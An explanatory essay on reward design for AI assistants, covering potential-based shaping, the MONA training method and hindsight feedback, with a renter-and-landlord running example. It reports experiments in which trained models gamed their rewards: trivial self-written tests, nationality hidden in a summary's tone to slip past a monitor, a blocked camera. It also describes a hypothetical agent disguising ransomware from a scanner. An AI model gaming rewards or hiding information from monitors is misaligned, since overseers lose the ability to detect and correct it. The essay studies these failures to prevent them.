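Carelessly combining rewards for the process with rewards for the outcome can change what an assistant aims for. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that process rewards are guaranteed to preserve the best outcome only if every action that maximises the total process reward also maximises the outcome. If an assistant earns 5 points for a good tenancy and 1 point each time it checks the landlord's record, ten pointless checks would earn it more than a good tenancy.

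A technique called potential-based shaping avoids this. Developers give each situation a score, Φ, for how promising it looks, and reward each step with

Φ(situation after the step) − Φ(situation before the step)

The assistant earns no reward for repeating a check that changes nothing. Over a whole task, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If Φ is zero at the end of every task, this total is the same whatever the assistant does, so the plan with the best measured outcome still earns the most reward, even if it works by gaming the measure.

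### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive for such plans. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the step with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

The overseer may be a person, an AI judge or a research team that studies the step for weeks. But the forecast must not depend on what happened after the step.

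Suppose an assistant manages the renter's tenancy for a year and earns more when the log shows fewer repairs. It could ask the landlord to take repair requests by phone, which keeps them out of the log. If the cleaner log will earn it 5 points and honest logging will earn it 2, ordinary training favours using the phone. Even without suspecting a trick, an overseer who sees no benefit to the renter might forecast −1 for the phone and 2 for honest logging, so MONA favours honest logging.

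Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the method in three settings:

| Task | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote valid tests that were trivial to pass, and poor programs | Passed fewer of its own tests but did better on independent ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid nationality in the summary's tone | Decided about as well as possible without nationality |
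| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes for extra reward | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model described a Welsh applicant as having "a very low debt-to-income ratio", but wrote that the margin "needs careful consideration" for an English applicant with the same finances. The second step then used the tone of each description to make the loan decision.

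The monitor had little effect on the result. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality. MONA prevented the trick because the later decision no longer affected the reward for the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues then made the reward depend on results again, by having a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and rewarding the summary according to how that decision turned out. The model again learned to pass nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of the summary. The researchers present this as one way hindsight feedback could fail. They expect a range of possibilities between an overseer's own forecast, which is safest, and a replay of the real outcome, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

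An overseer who relies on a forecast can still approve the trick if the forecast predicts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a prediction market on the loan agent's reward. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the prediction was high.

Forecasts also have to be good enough to learn from. Heath (2026) returned to the box task in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original data, a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of runs after ordinary training, and behaved as intended in 99.9% after training with MONA and a perfect overseer. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a simple model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best version, the agent never blocked the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath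 trained it for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it may not have been competent enough to block the camera.

### When to trust a forecast and when to trust a result

In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues rely on the overseer's forecast because an agent can game results. Liang and colleagues are concerned that an assistant can sway the person who makes the forecast, so they use hindsight feedback, which relies on results instead.

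MONA and hindsight feedback also address different failures. MONA prevents plans in which one step sets up a reward for a later one. A single piece of advice has no later step, so for the question about the two flats MONA is the same as immediate feedback and has the same problems of judging by tone and missing facts. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA cannot fix sycophancy within a single reply. Hindsight feedback can help with this, because flattering the user does not change whether the flat is damp.

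Which to trust depends on what the assistant can influence:

| | The assistant cannot easily influence the record of results | The assistant can influence the record |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can judge the step | Either works, and results can be used to check the forecasts | Trust the forecast |
| The overseer can't judge the step, or the assistant can sway the overseer | Trust the results, given enough similar cases | Trust neither, and limit what the assistant may do |

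Advice about the flats mostly belongs in the bottom-left cell, since the assistant can mislead the renter but has no access to the landlord's repair record. An agent that files the repair requests itself belongs in the right-hand column. The bottom-right cell is the hardest case, and neither method solves it.

Like Byrnes, Farquhar and colleagues accept that developers of current systems can fix a measure when an agent games it, and they don't recommend MONA for such systems. They worry about stronger agents whose tricks developers can't detect. They imagine an agent that discovers it can earn money by sending ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code, but further training that penalizes the agent for code the scanner flags could teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

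MONA can also keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have forecast a poor result, so MONA would probably never have taught the program to play it. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement for the same reason. But the rules of Go define winning exactly. When the measure of success is imperfect, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be exploiting flaws in the measure, and people can't tell which from the score alone.

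Developers can still use past results to improve the overseer's forecasts, which then train the assistant. A surveyor who has seen fresh paint hide damp in a hundred flats can judge advice about the next one without waiting for winter to see whether damp appears. A human overseer can also refuse to reward a trick that raised past scores, whereas an automatic predictor of the score would reward it.

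### Whose outcomes count

True utility, like most outcome signals, counts only the effects on the user. Suppose two people want the hill flat and the assistant advises one of them to overstate their income. That person gains 3 units by getting the flat, the other applicant loses 3, and the landlord loses 1 by taking on more risk. The total effect is −1, but a developer who records only the user's outcome sees a gain of 3. If every applicant gets the same advice, nobody gains an advantage, and landlords stop believing what applicants tell them.

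The loan task shows how this could affect training. Using nationality improved the measured return but harmed the rejected applicants. A larger or more accurate record of those returns would have strengthened the incentive to discriminate.

Developers could measure effects on other people, but they would first have to find the people affected. The rejected applicant for the hill flat never used the assistant and doesn't appear in its records. Raters giving process feedback need less information, because they can see in the transcript that the assistant recommended a lie. This helps only if their instructions tell them to consider other people, since a rater who judges only how useful the advice is to the renter could also approve the lie. Someone also has to decide how much the other applicant's loss should count, and they can't work that out from results alone.

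### Learning from real harm

Collecting outcome feedback on bad advice requires someone to follow it. In the opening example, 200 people follow the poor advice, and about 20 more of them have a bad result than would have with the good advice. A trial with informed volunteers and compensation might be acceptable if the harm is a lost deposit, but if the advice concerns drug doses, nobody should wait for results from 200 pairs. Experts have to review the reasoning first, and simulated outcomes can reveal some dangers before real people are exposed to them.

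The usual argument for recording harm from assistants' advice is that assistants already advise millions of people, so the harm happens whether or not anyone records it. That is a good reason to keep records, but it doesn't justify continuing to give advice that the records show to be harmful. A developer that sees harm accumulating could get better data by waiting, but its users would be better off if it stopped at once. Medical trials handle this conflict by giving an independent board access to the results as they come in, so that it can recommend stopping early. A developer could do the same, and could also warn people who have already received the advice.

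Studying only the harms would let luck influence the feedback again. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well. A developer who reviews only bad tenancies will punish some sound advice that had an unlucky result, and will miss reckless advice that happened to work. Reviewing the reasoning in a random sample of all cases, including the successful ones, could catch some of the reckless advice before it hurts anyone.
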